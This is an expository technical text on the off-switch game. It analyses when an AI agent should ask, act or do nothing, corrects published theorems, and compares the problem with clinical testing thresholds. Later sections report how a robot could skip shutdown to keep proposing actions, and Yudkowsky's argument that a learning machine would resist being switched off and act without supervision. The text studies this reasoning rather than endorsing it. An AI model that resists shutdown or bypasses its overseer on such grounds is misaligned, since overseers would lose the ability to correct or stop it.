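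Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random switch-off to lightning, and a person's decisions can be just as uninformative. Deferring to a user who approves every request (a+ = a− = 1) is the same as acting, and deferring to one who refuses every request (a+ = a− = 0) is the same as doing nothing. Deferring to somebody who approves 80% of requests without reading them cuts the expected value of a promising action by a fifth.

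If a+ is below a−, the overseer's answers are still informative, but a yes is evidence that the action is harmful. Suppose a faulty connection reverses most of Harriet's yeses and most of her noes, so that the rates Robbie observes are 0.2 and 0.9. Obeying the answers it hears is worth 3.6 − 7.2 = −3.6. Doing the opposite would be worth 0.8 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 13.6, but deferring rules that out. Booking is the best of the three options.

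### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce fallible overseers with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. It may have a real fault, but a toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond to it properly. They add that the argument is about the capacity to reason and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

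In the earlier steering example, driving on to the next exit had G = 28.5 and L = 3.5, measured against stopping in the lane, so driving on was worth 25. If the overseer is a toddler who hits the button half the time, whatever the state of the steering, deferring is worth 12.5. If the overseer is an adult who would let the car continue 95% of the time when the steering is sound and 30% of the time when it is faulty, deferring is worth about 26.0. That is more than driving on without asking, so the car should ask if asking takes no time.

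The adult's advantage is small. If he let the car continue only 90% of the time instead of 95% when the steering was sound, deferring would be worth 24.6 and the car should drive on without asking. When an action is already likely to be good, an overseer's false alarms matter more than missed faults, because there are many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a fault.

### Misleading signals

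Neth gives the overseer a single error rate, ε. With that probability she refuses a hotel she would like, and with the same probability she approves one she would dislike. This makes a+ = 1 − ε and a− = ε, and the margin simplifies to

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L).

Deferring is best if ε is below min(G, L)/(G + L). In the original hotel example, the limit is 8/26, or about 31%, so an overseer who is wrong three times in ten is still worth asking. For the confident assistant, the limit is 0.5/41, the 1.2% that Neth reports, and above that it does better to book without asking.

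The overseer's error may have causes other than poor judgement. Neth mentions a noisy channel that garbles the user's speech, a user who lies about what she wants, and one who deceives herself about it. Engineers can perhaps fix the channel, but not the self-deception. People may also mislead for strategic reasons, though *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* argues that a human has no incentive to deceive a robot that aims to maximise her payoff, except when random noise would distort her final decision. The other sources of error remain even when the robot shares the human's goal.

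At an error rate of 2%, asking and then obeying the answer is worth 39.68 to the confident assistant, slightly less than the 40 it gets by booking. Good's theorem on free information still holds, and the assistant satisfies all of its assumptions. If the assistant could hear the answer and then choose for itself, it would get exactly 40, because it would book regardless of her answer. Even after a refusal, booking has an expected value of about 2.8, because there is about a 16% chance that she really wants the hotel, and the average gain if she does is 45, while the average loss if she doesn't is 5.

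One reply is that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic, but Neth answers that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, if the assistant is confident enough. This follows from the formula, because min(G, L)/(G + L) goes to zero as L does. Another reply is that designers could build the machine to assume that its users never send misleading signals. That would make the car obey the toddler, and Neth doubts that it would work for a capable system, which needs an accurate model of human psychology for tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.

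A harder objection is that the assistant is right not to ask, given what it believes. Neth accepts this where the machine starts from a reasonable prior, and in the example asking would leave the user only 0.32 worse off on average. But not asking can do much more harm when the prior is wrong. Suppose the assistant believes that U lies between −10 and 90, but across its actual customers U is spread evenly between −60 and 40. If the overseer is perfect, the assistant still asks, and its customers gain 8 on average. If the overseer is wrong 2% of the time, the assistant books without asking and its customers lose 10 on average, although asking would still have gained them about 7.5.

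The overseer's mistakes directly cause hardly any of the fall from 8 to −10. They give the agent a reason to rely on its own beliefs, and errors in those beliefs cause the rest. Neth's high-stakes example, taken from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that was quite confident in the plan, and slightly unsure that it would learn our real preferences by asking, might carry it out without asking.

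### Five numbers and an anti-rational human

The formula a+G − a−L is a corrected and shortened version of the main theorem of Wängberg and colleagues. They wanted a result that would hold for any belief. They also objected to the original paper's use of game theory, which studies rational players, because a human who makes mistakes isn't rational.

One solution is to treat the overseer's mistakes as uncertainty about what she is trying to achieve. If she picks the better of two options with probability p, she behaves exactly like a rational player who maximises her utility with probability p and otherwise maximises its negative. A player who maximises the negative is called "anti-rational". The equivalence holds because, with only two options, someone who chooses wrongly picks the same option as someone who wants the worst outcome.

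A fictional player called Nature then draws the value of U and the human's type, and the robot sees neither. Game theorists call this a Harsanyi transformation, which turns uncertainty about the rules of a game into uncertainty about a random draw. Only the sign of U affects what the human prefers, so Wängberg and colleagues reduce the possibilities to four, combining a good or bad action with a rational or anti-rational human. The robot and a rational human want the same thing, while an anti-rational human loses whatever the robot gains.

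The theorem uses five numbers, shown here for the hotel with rates of 0.9 and 0.2.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_u^+ | Probability that U is zero or more | 0.6 |
| e_u^+ | Average of U when it is zero or more | 30 |
| e_u^− | Average of U when it is negative | −20 |
| p_r^+ | Probability that the human is rational if the action is good | 0.9 |
| p_r^− | Probability that she is rational if the action is bad | 0.8 |

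The probability that U is negative is p_u^− = 1 − p_u^+, and the probabilities that the human is anti-rational are p_ar^+ = 1 − p_r^+ and p_ar^− = 1 − p_r^−. An anti-rational human approves bad actions, so a+ is p_r^+ and a− is p_ar^−.

Theorem 9 gives the value of deferring as

p_u^+ p_r^+ e_u^+ + p_u^− p_r^− e_u^−.

The printed formula contains a misprint. It has p_r^− where the proof directly below it has p_ar^−, and the proof is right because a bad action goes ahead only when the human is anti-rational. The printed formula would make deferring to a perfect overseer worth G − L, no better than acting, which contradicts Theorem 1. In the hotel example, it gives deferring a value of 16.2 − 6.4 = 9.8 instead of 14.6, so anyone who relied on it would tell Robbie to book.

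Corollary 10 has a worse error. It prefers acting to deferring when

−p_u^+ p_r^+ e_u^+ + p_u^− p_r^− e_u^− > 0.

The average loss e_u^− is a negative number, so neither term on the left can ever be positive. Taken literally, the corollary means that a robot should never prefer acting, however confident it is and however poor its overseer. The missing term, p_u^+ e_u^+, appears without explanation in the third line of the proof. Subtracting the corrected value of deferring from the value of acting gives the right condition:

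p_u^+ p_ar^+ e_u^+ + p_u^− p_r^− e_u^− > 0

In the shorter notation, this condition is (1 − a+)G > (1 − a−)L, which gives the upper end of the range. For the confident assistant with rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the left side is 4.05 and the right side is 0.4. The difference is 3.65, the gap between 40 and 36.35.

The choice between the options depends on only three numbers, G/L and the two approval rates. Wängberg and colleagues describe their five numbers as both necessary and sufficient, but the decision does not require all five, because the probabilities and averages matter only through G and L. Whether the five are sufficient depends on the kind of mistakes the overseer makes.

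### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

The proof of Theorem 9 multiplies the probability that the action is good and the human rational by the average of U over all good actions, but it should use the average over only the good actions that she approves. The two averages agree if, among actions with the same sign of U, her chance of error doesn't depend on the size of U. But Wängberg and colleagues say that their model allows the human's behaviour to depend on U in any way, and in that general case her approval rates alone are not enough.

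The repair is to weight each approval by the utility at stake:

a+ = expected gain from the good actions she approves / G

a− = expected loss from the bad actions she approves / L

With these definitions, a+G − a−L is exact for any belief and any overseer, and so is the range for G/L.

The difference can be large. Suppose that a good action is worth either 1 or 59, with equal probability, and that the overseer approves half of the good actions worth 1 and all of those worth 59. Her plain approval rate is 0.75. Her weighted rate is (0.5 × 1 + 59)/60, or 0.992, because the good actions she refuses are worth only 1 each. The average gain is 30, as in the hotel example, so G is still 18. Suppose also that L is still 8 and that she approves half of all bad actions regardless of size. An agent using the plain rate would value deferring at 9.5 and would act instead, because acting is worth 10. Deferring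 is actually worth 13.85.

Plain rates can also make an overseer look better than she is. Suppose 95% of bad actions are worth −1 and the rest are worth −100, and she refuses all of the first kind but none of the second. She stops 95% of bad actions but, weighted by utility, lets through 84% of the harm. If good and bad actions are equally likely, good ones are worth 2, and she approves all the good ones, then the plain rates put the value of deferring at about 0.85. Its actual value is −1.5, so the agent should do nothing.

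*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* calls the idea of an anti-rational human artificial and counterintuitive, because it treats someone who makes mistakes as if she were trying to minimise her own utility. The criticism doesn't affect the algebra, since "anti-rational" is only a label for the cases where she answers wrongly. But the label encourages the mistaken assumption that she is as likely to make large errors as small ones. A person who wanted the worst outcome would approve a catastrophe at least as readily as a nuisance, while one who is tired or short of time is more likely to slip when the options are nearly equal.

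The paper's alternative is a human with *bounded rationality*, who chooses sensibly within the limits of her time and mental capacity. In one version, she cannot tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than a fixed amount. Suppose Harriet's limit is 10, and she tosses a coin whenever U is between −10 and 10. Asking her about the original hotel is then worth 17.5, just short of the 18 from a perfect overseer. An estimate based only on how often she approves helpful actions (0.917) and harmful ones (0.125) would be 15.5, because it ignores the fact that she makes mistakes only when U is close to zero and little is at stake.

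In the signalling paper, a human who can't tell two options apart chooses both at once instead of flipping a coin. The payoff is then a set of two values, each reduced by a penalty for imprecision, and the robot compares either the worse or the better value with its other options. When the robot is certain of the human's utilities, deferring loses to another option only if the difference is too small for her to detect.

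Bias is another kind of mistake that plain rates misjudge. Suppose Harriet approves the hotel only if U exceeds some threshold t. A positive t describes someone who is reluctant to spend, and a negative t someone who agrees too easily. With U spread evenly from −40 to 60, asking her is worth

(60² − t²)/200 = 18 − t²/200.

Asking is worth more than 10, the value of booking, for every t between −40 and 40. At t = 30, she refuses half of the hotels she would have liked, and asking is worth 13.5. If Robbie used only her approval rates, 0.5 for good hotels and 0 for bad ones, he would value asking at 9 and book instead. At t = 39, she refuses 65% of good bookings, and asking is still worth about 0.4 more than booking.

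She is useful because her bias doesn't change how she ranks the hotels, so she refuses the worst ones first. The confident assistant can tolerate less bias because it expects so few bad bookings. If U is spread evenly from −10 to 90 and she approves only bookings with U above t, asking her has an expected value of 40.5 − t²/200. That exceeds the 40 expected from booking without asking only if t is between −10 and 10.

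### The noisy overseer and Theorem 2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes as noise. Their human is *noisily rational*: she often errs when little is at stake and rarely when much is. She approves an action of utility U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how unreliable the overseer is. As β approaches zero, she becomes a perfect judge, and as it grows without limit, her answers become no better than a coin toss. If β is 10, she answers wrongly 47% of the time when a hotel is worth +1 or −1, 27% of the time when it is worth +10 or −10, and 5% of the time when it is worth +30 or −30.

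Theorem 2 applies to an agent whose belief is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

A *correction* happens when the overseer overrides the agent's best guess. It is a refusal when μ is positive, because the agent would otherwise act, and an approval when μ is negative, because the agent would otherwise do nothing. The second term, |μ| Pr(correction), is what the agent would lose by handing over control if corrections were just as frequent but came at random, and so reflected nothing the overseer knows.

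The first term is the benefit of what she knows. π′(U) is the slope of the approval curve, or how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and E[π′(U)] is the average slope over the agent's belief. If the average slope is zero or negative, deferring can't be strictly better than the alternatives. Because the average slope is multiplied by σ², the same overseer is more valuable to an agent that is more uncertain.

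To derive the formula, start from the value of deferring, E[Uπ(U)]. This always equals μE[π(U)] plus the covariance of U and π(U), which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If μ is positive, subtracting the value of acting, μ, leaves the covariance minus μ times the probability of refusal. If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and the remaining term is −|μ| times the probability of approval. So for any belief at all,

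Δ = covariance of U and π(U) − |μ| Pr(correction).

For a normally distributed belief, integration by parts turns the covariance into σ²E[π′(U)]. (The published proof sketch swaps the cases of positive and negative μ at one step, but the theorem is correct.) The covariance form is more useful for lopsided beliefs. In the hotel example with a uniform belief and rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the covariance is 8.4 and the probability of correction is 0.38, so Δ is 8.4 − 3.8 = 4.6, as before.

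For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. The numerator is large when her answer is hard to predict. If she is almost sure to refuse or to approve, the agent learns little from her answer and has little reason to wait for it. Dividing by β gives less weight to unpredictability that comes from noise rather than from U.

The logistic curve has no closed formula for these averages, but another standard model of noise does. In the main model of *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human adds a random error to the utility of each option and picks whichever looks better. If her combined error about U is normal with standard deviation τ, she approves with probability Φ(U/τ). (If each option has its own independent error of standard deviation s, then τ is s√2. One of the paper's equations omits the √2, though its later calculation of the payoffs includes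 it.) With r standing for √(σ² + τ²), deferring is worth

μΦ(μ/r) + (σ²/r)φ(μ/r).

When τ = 1, the overseer approves with probability Φ(U). If μ is also 1, the two terms of Theorem 2 are as follows.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope, E[π′(U)] | 0.220 | 0.161 |
| Benefit of what she knows, σ²E[π′(U)] | 0.220 | 0.646 |
| Cost of random corrections, \|μ\| Pr(correction) | 0.240 | 0.327 |
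| Δ | −0.020 | 0.318 |
| Δ with a perfect overseer | 0.083 | 0.396 |

With σ = 1, the agent should act without asking. Its unaided choice is wrong about 16% of the time, but the overseer would overrule it 24% of the time, and the losses it faces are mostly small ones that she is bad at spotting. With σ = 2, the average slope of her approval curve is lower, because more of the agent's belief lies where the curve is flat. But σ² is four times as large, and deferring captures about four-fifths of what a perfect overseer would offer. Deferring becomes better than acting when σ exceeds about 1.07.

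If Robbie's belief about the hotel is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 28.9, and Harriet's own error has a standard deviation of 30, the same formula gives deferring a value of about 13.7, compared with 10 for booking. Asking Harriet would therefore beat booking even if she were as unsure of her reaction to the hotel as Robbie is, provided her errors were independent of his.

For the logistic curve, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found an exact boundary that the original paper had only plotted. Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

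|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

To prove this, take μ to be positive, so that Δ is minus the average of U/(1 + e^(U/β)), the value lost through refusals. This expression is e^(−U/(2β)) times an odd function of U, meaning one whose value at −U is the negative of its value at U. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−U/(2β)) only rescales it and moves its centre down by σ²/(2β), so Δ is proportional to minus the average of the odd function over the shifted curve. That average is zero when the shifted curve is centred at zero, which happens when μ = σ²/(2β). If μ is larger, refusals lose more value than they save.

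With μ = 1 and β = 1, the agent should defer if σ is at least 1.41. In the hotel example, it should defer if β is at most about 42. At β = 42, Harriet is so noisy that she would approve the best possible hotel, worth +60, only 81% of the time, and the worst, worth −40, 28% of the time. Under the exact uniform belief, deferring is still better by about 0.15 at that value of β, so the normal approximation is close here.

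Agrawal and colleagues use a symmetry to handle negative μ. If the overseer is as likely to approve an action worth x as to refuse one worth −x, then reversing the sign of every value in the agent's belief leaves Δ unchanged. An agent outside the boundary acts if μ is positive and does nothing if μ is negative. The first two rows of the hotel table also have values with opposite signs, but with approval rates of 0.9 and 0.2 their margins are 4.6 and 3.6, because that overseer approves 20% of bad bookings and refuses only 10% of good ones.

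An agent that replaces its belief with a single best estimate in effect sets σ to zero. The benefit term in Theorem 2 then disappears, leaving only the loss from corrections. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* tested this in 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot learned a human's utilities from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose among the three options. Robots that kept only the most probable utility function, which the paper likens to using a neural network, never deferred. Robots that kept some measure of their uncertainty did defer, and it made relatively little difference whether they computed it with a crude approximation or one that took more computation.

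## The cost of asking, and asking more than once

An overseer's answer is rarely free. Harriet has to read Robbie's proposal, think about it and reply. If a question costs c, measured on the same scale as U, then deferring to a perfect overseer is worth G − c, and the margin of deferring becomes

Δ = min(G, L) − c.

Asking about the hotel is worthwhile only if it costs less than 8. For the confident assistant, whose range runs from −10 to 90, the limit is 0.5. The limit is lower if the overseer makes mistakes. At approval rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the hotel's limit falls to 4.6, so a question that costs 5 is not worth asking this overseer, though it would be worth asking one who makes no mistakes.

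When asking has a cost, the agent no longer has to propose every action that has some chance of helping, which was an awkward result of the version where asking is free. If an action has a 1% chance of being worth +10 and otherwise does harm, G is 0.1, so the agent should propose it only if asking costs less than 0.1.

We can measure c by finding the smallest guaranteed improvement for which Harriet would answer a message. If she would answer one to get a hotel that is 2 units better, but not for any smaller improvement, c is 2.

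### Delay

Waiting can also shrink the gain. Suppose that only a fraction d of it remains by the time Harriet answers. Deferring to a perfect overseer is then worth dG, which beats acting only if

dG > G − L.

For the hotel, d must exceed 10/18, or 0.556. If the chance that the room is still free halves every hour, Robbie can wait about 51 minutes for an answer. The confident assistant needs d to be above 0.988, so it can wait about one minute.

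A delay of this kind can make asking worse than acting, but never worse than doing nothing. When the range is −60 to 40, Robbie would not book on its own, so a late yes is still better than no booking. A question with no fixed cost is therefore worth asking however slow the answer, but one with a fixed cost above 8 is not.

If the overseer has approval rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and losing the room prevents both good and bad bookings, deferring is worth 14.6d. Robbie then needs d to be above 0.685 and can wait only 33 minutes.

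Suppose instead that the room stays available but its price rises by k while Harriet thinks. She now approves only if U exceeds k, so deferring is worth (60 − k)²/200. Deferring is better than booking at once if k is below about 15.3. This is nearly twice the fixed cost that Robbie could accept, because Harriet pays the higher price only if she still wants the room.

When inaction does harm, it is easy to count the harm from delay twice. A patient who gets worse while a junior doctor checks with the consultant before giving a drug would also get worse if the doctor did nothing. Only the benefit the drug loses by starting late counts against asking.

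Competition can also be a reason not to wait. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still do so in a group. Suppose Robbie and another assistant both want the last room for their users. If Robbie thinks there is more than a 44% chance that the other assistant will take it while Harriet decides, d is below 0.556 and Robbie should book at once. The other assistant can reason the same way, so both may try to book without asking, even though each would have asked if it were alone.

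### The two thresholds

An agent that can only act or do nothing needs one threshold for p, the probability of a gain. An agent that can also ask needs two, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

To find them, hold the average gain g and the average loss l fixed and let p vary. Deferring beats doing nothing when

a+pg − a−(1 − p)l > c,

and it beats acting when

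(1 − a−)(1 − p)l − (1 − a+)pg > c.

Solving each for p gives the range in which asking is best:

(a−l + c) / (a+g + a−l) < p < ((1 − a−)l − c) / ((1 − a+)g + (1 − a−)l)

With a gain of 30, a loss of 20, approval rates of 0.9 and 0.2 and a cost of 1, the lower threshold is 5/31 and the upper one is 15/19. The agent should ask when p is between 0.161 and 0.789. A higher cost narrows the range from both ends:

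| Cost of asking | Do nothing if p is below | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.789 |
| 4 | 0.258 | 0.632 |
| 8 | 0.387 | 0.421 |

The thresholds meet at p = 0.4, which is the old threshold l/(g + l). G and L are equal there, so acting and doing nothing look equally good to the agent, and the overseer's answer is most useful. Her answer is then worth (a+ − a−) × gl/(g + l), which is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. If a question costs more than that, the agent should not ask at any value of p.

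Fixing g and l makes the range look wider than it is for the hotel, where the possible losses shrink as a gain becomes likelier. With a perfect overseer and a cost of 1, the formula gives a range of 0.033 to 0.95. If we instead shift Robbie's 100-unit belief up and down, asking is best when p is between 0.141 and 0.859.

### Testing a patient

Doctors use the same two thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. It calls the lower threshold the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. Between the two, the doctor should order the test and use its result to decide whether to treat, just as a deferring agent lets the overseer decide whether it acts.

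For a test that does no harm itself, Medical Algorithms' *Testing and test treatment thresholds* gives the lower threshold in terms of the test's sensitivity and specificity, the probability that it is negative in a healthy patient:

testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × risk / [(1 − specificity) × risk + sensitivity × benefit]

Here the risk is the harm the treatment can do, and the benefit is the harm from the disease that the treatment prevents. With a benefit of 30, a risk of 20, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the result is 4/31, or 0.129, as shown in the first row of the table. If the test itself is risky or expensive, that risk or expense enters the calculation as c does above.

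*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the test as splitting a single treatment threshold into two, with the gap between them depending on how far each result shifts the odds. In the example with no cost, the treatment threshold of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. Dividing 2/3 by 4.5, the factor for a positive result, gives the odds at the testing threshold. Multiplying 2/3 by 8, the factor for a negative result, gives the odds at the test-treatment threshold.

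A case from rural Burkina Faso shows how much the cost can matter. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) asked whether nurses should test feverish patients for malaria, treat them without testing or do neither. For patients aged five or over, whom they classed as adults, they put the excess mortality of untreated malaria at 0.14% and that of treatment at 0.01%, though they thought the treatment figure was probably too high. Counting only deaths, these figures make treatment better than no treatment if the probability of malaria exceeds 7.1%.

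In the rainy season, the test replaced that threshold with two, 3% and 60.9%. A feverish adult's 25.1% chance of malaria fell between them, so the nurse should test. But the test cost €0.71 and a course of the recommended drugs cost €2. When Bisoffi and colleagues included those prices and valued each death averted at €3,150, the treatment threshold rose to 52.5%, and the test was worth using only if it cost less than €0.64. The nurse should therefore neither test nor give those drugs.

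The formula for the cost at which the range closes gives the same price. On these figures, treatment gains about €2.10 (g) for a patient with malaria and loses about €2.32 (l) for one without, so gl/(g + l) is about €1.10. The thresholds of 3% and 60.9% imply that the test was positive in about 97% of adults with malaria and 39% of those without. Multiplying the difference, 0.58, by €1.10 gives €0.64.

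With an older drug combination that cost €0.14, the treatment threshold fell to 10.3%, and the best choice for the same adult changed again, to treating without testing. So any of the three options could be best for the same patient with the same probability of malaria, depending on whether Bisoffi and colleagues counted money and which drug the nurse had.

They also note that in earlier studies health workers often prescribed malaria drugs despite a negative test result. If a nurse would treat the patient whatever the result, the test costs money without changing the treatment.

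### Interrupting a user

The three-way choice appeared in software design well before the off-switch game. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a software assistant from Microsoft Research that worked inside the Outlook email program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

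Horvitz starts from four utilities, as Pauker and Kassirer do. If we plot the expected utilities of acting and not acting against the probability that the user wants the service, we get two straight lines that cross at the threshold for acting. Asking adds a third line. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, explains in lecture slides that the analysis then has two threshold probabilities, which separate inaction, dialogue and autonomous action.

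With invented utilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Without the middle row, the assistant should act if the probability exceeds 0.5. With it, the assistant should do nothing below 1/6, ask between 1/6 and 5/6, and act above 5/6. These figures assume that the user loses 0.1 from an interruption. For a busy user who loses 0.3, the middle row becomes 0.7 and 0.5, and the thresholds meet at 0.5, so the assistant should never ask.

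How much an interruption disrupts someone depends on the moment, and Horvitz recommends that software model the user's attention and wait for a less distracting time. LookOut also limited the disruption from questions that the user ignored. It waited, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, then displayed an apology and disappeared.

The designers could also reduce the harm a mistaken action would do. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. This smaller action helps less when the user wants it, but it rarely puts an appointment in the wrong place. Reducing the loss lowers both thresholds, so the assistant can act more often without asking. Robbie could similarly book a room with free cancellation.

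### When an agent has a reason to stop asking

In the off-switch game, an agent that avoids a penalty for asking by not asking also bypasses the person who could stop it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of games in which a robot and a human share a utility function that only the human knows. The off-switch game is a simple example. "Corrigibility" here means that the robot gives the human an opportunity to switch it off.

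Freedman and Gleave argue that once asking for feedback has a downside, a robot's best policy probably won't be to ask every time. The robot will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to refuse, which is strictly incorrigible. But they point out that a household robot that asked before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be so annoying that it would be almost useless, and they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

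Their argument also implies a tradeoff between how often the robot asks and how reliable the answers are. People judge small, immediate steps better than long plans with many branches, so a designer might have the robot ask about one step at a time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the length of the task. Asking for one approval of the whole plan interrupts the human less, but the human is more likely to get it wrong.

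*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* includes a cost for each message between the human and the robot. The cost of messages the human has already sent is the same whatever the robot does next, so only the extra message needed for deferring affects its choice. With any such cost, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, whereas without the cost it would be indifferent between deferring to her and deciding for itself.

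The paper concludes that a human who wants to keep her off switch should not penalise messages to the robot. This is sound advice for rewarding the robot, but her time is still valuable, and a robot that treats her attention as free will ask her about every mug.

The way the paper measures the cost also has a problem. A utility function that a robot has learned from comparisons has no natural unit, so the paper suggests setting the cost in proportion to the size of the status quo's utility. But the function's zero is as arbitrary as its unit, and under the usual convention that doing nothing is worth 0, the cost would also be 0. Setting the cost by comparing a question with a definite improvement, like the hotel that is 2 units better, avoids this.

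### One answer for several decisions

A question is worth more if its answer settles more than one decision. Suppose Robbie is deciding whether to make five bookings at the same hotel, each with the same unknown U, and a question costs 10. That is too much for a single booking, but one answer from a perfect overseer settles all five. Asking is then worth 5 × 18 − 10 = 80, while booking all five without asking is worth 50. In general, it is worth asking one question about n identical choices if its cost c is less than n times min(G, L).

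Once Harriet has answered, asking her again has no value. If she says yes, Robbie's belief runs from 0 to 60, so L is zero. If she says no, it runs from −40 to 0, so G is zero. Either way, min(G, L) is zero, so if asking has any positive cost, Robbie should make the other four decisions alone.

Grouping decisions works much less well if they are independent. Suppose the five bookings are at different hotels, and their values are unrelated but have the same range. If Robbie asks Harriet to accept or refuse all five as a package, her answer raises the expected utility only from 50 to about 58, because the good and bad hotels mostly offset each other. Asking about each hotel separately would raise it to 90, before subtracting the cost of asking. If each question costs 10, neither approach is worthwhile, because the package question adds only about 8 and the five separate questions add 40 but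 cost 50.

It can be worth asking a fallible overseer twice. With approval rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a yes puts the hotel's G/L above the range where deferring is best, so Robbie should book, while a no leaves it just inside that range. After a no, a second answer whose errors were independent of the first's would be worth 0.9 for one booking, or 3.6 if it settled the remaining four. If asking again lowers the payoff by 1 and four bookings remain, Robbie should therefore ask again after a no but not after a yes. In practice, people who misjudge something once tend to repeat the mistake, so the second answer is usually worth less.

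More rounds also give the agent a reason to stay switched on. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but the other action might be good, and 99 rounds remain. Even if the robot gave that other action only a 1% chance of being worth +1, staying on to propose it would be worth 0.99 and shutting down would be worth 0. So the robot skips the round and stays on.

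Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which refuses the proposed action without ordering a shutdown. A rational human would then order a shutdown only if no other action was worth proposing, and the robot would have no reason to disobey. They add that even without this fix, the robot in this example fails fairly safely, because it pauses instead of carrying out the action the human refused.

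### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, thinks learning undermines deference altogether, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes his argument and an exchange about it with Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

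The argument begins with an agent that wants to maximise human utility but doesn't know what it is. Its designers have given it starting beliefs and a rule for learning from what people do. Given all the evidence there is, the agent would settle on some utility function, called its target. If the designers got the beliefs or the rule wrong, the target may differ from what people want.

The essay illustrates the case for deference with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a guess is worth 0.5. If the machine lets itself be switched off, people will carry on without it and achieve some share h of the best result,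 so it should accept shutdown if h is above 0.5. With a million possibilities left instead of two, a guess would be nearly worthless, and the machine should accept shutdown even if h were tiny.

Yudkowsky objects that the machine can do better by refusing to be switched off, finding out which product people want, and then making it. If finding out reduces the value by k, this option is worth 1 − k, which is better than shutdown unless people would achieve almost everything by themselves. The machine can learn from the programmer's attempt to switch it off whether or not the switch works, so it doesn't have to obey her to use that information.

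The machine must also stop learning at some point, but Yudkowsky stresses that it doesn't have to be certain first. It stops when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the cost of getting it. For example, the confident assistant still assigns a 10% probability to its user objecting, but it books without asking because asking has a cost of 1 and a perfect answer would be worth only 0.5.

Finally, the machine can foresee all this. If it expects to end up pursuing its target without supervision, and expects the result to be better than anything people would achieve without it, it has a reason to protect itself now, while it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky concludes that uncertainty about human preferences does not make a machine easier to switch off, because people need to switch it off only when its target is wrong, and in that case it will resist.

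The argument is consistent with Theorem 1, because the robot in the off-switch game can't both bypass the human and learn from her. But it threatens the theorem's purpose. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, says that a first version of an advanced system may have errors in its code, so we want it to accept redirection despite them. In the off-switch game, the robot accepts redirection only while instructions reduce its uncertainty.

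### Replies

Russell answers that "keep observing" is itself an action that people might object to, since the machine might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless it is sure that staying on is harmless, it should ask about that too. He adds that a machine is indifferent about asking only if it already knows what the human will decide. But this assumes that asking has no cost. If the machine thinks staying on is very unlikely to do harm, L is small, and even a small cost is enough to make it stay on without asking.

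He also thinks that a machine could become certain of a terrible target only if its designers had initially given the truth a probability of zero. If the target were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the available utility, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replies that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down would leave the machine's average estimate far from human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the crux as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. That depends on how well people can specify a learner, which comparing expected utilities can't resolve.

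Human preferences also change, so there may always be more to learn. Suppose Robbie knows that Harriet likes the hotel, but each month there is a 2% chance that she permanently stops liking it, after which it is worth −20. Counting only the next booking, the expected loss from booking without asking is 0.4 after one month, 0.8 after two and 1.2 after three. If asking is worth −1, Robbie should check about every three months. The machine therefore continues to defer at times, but only if its model allows for change, and only as often as the rate of change justifies.

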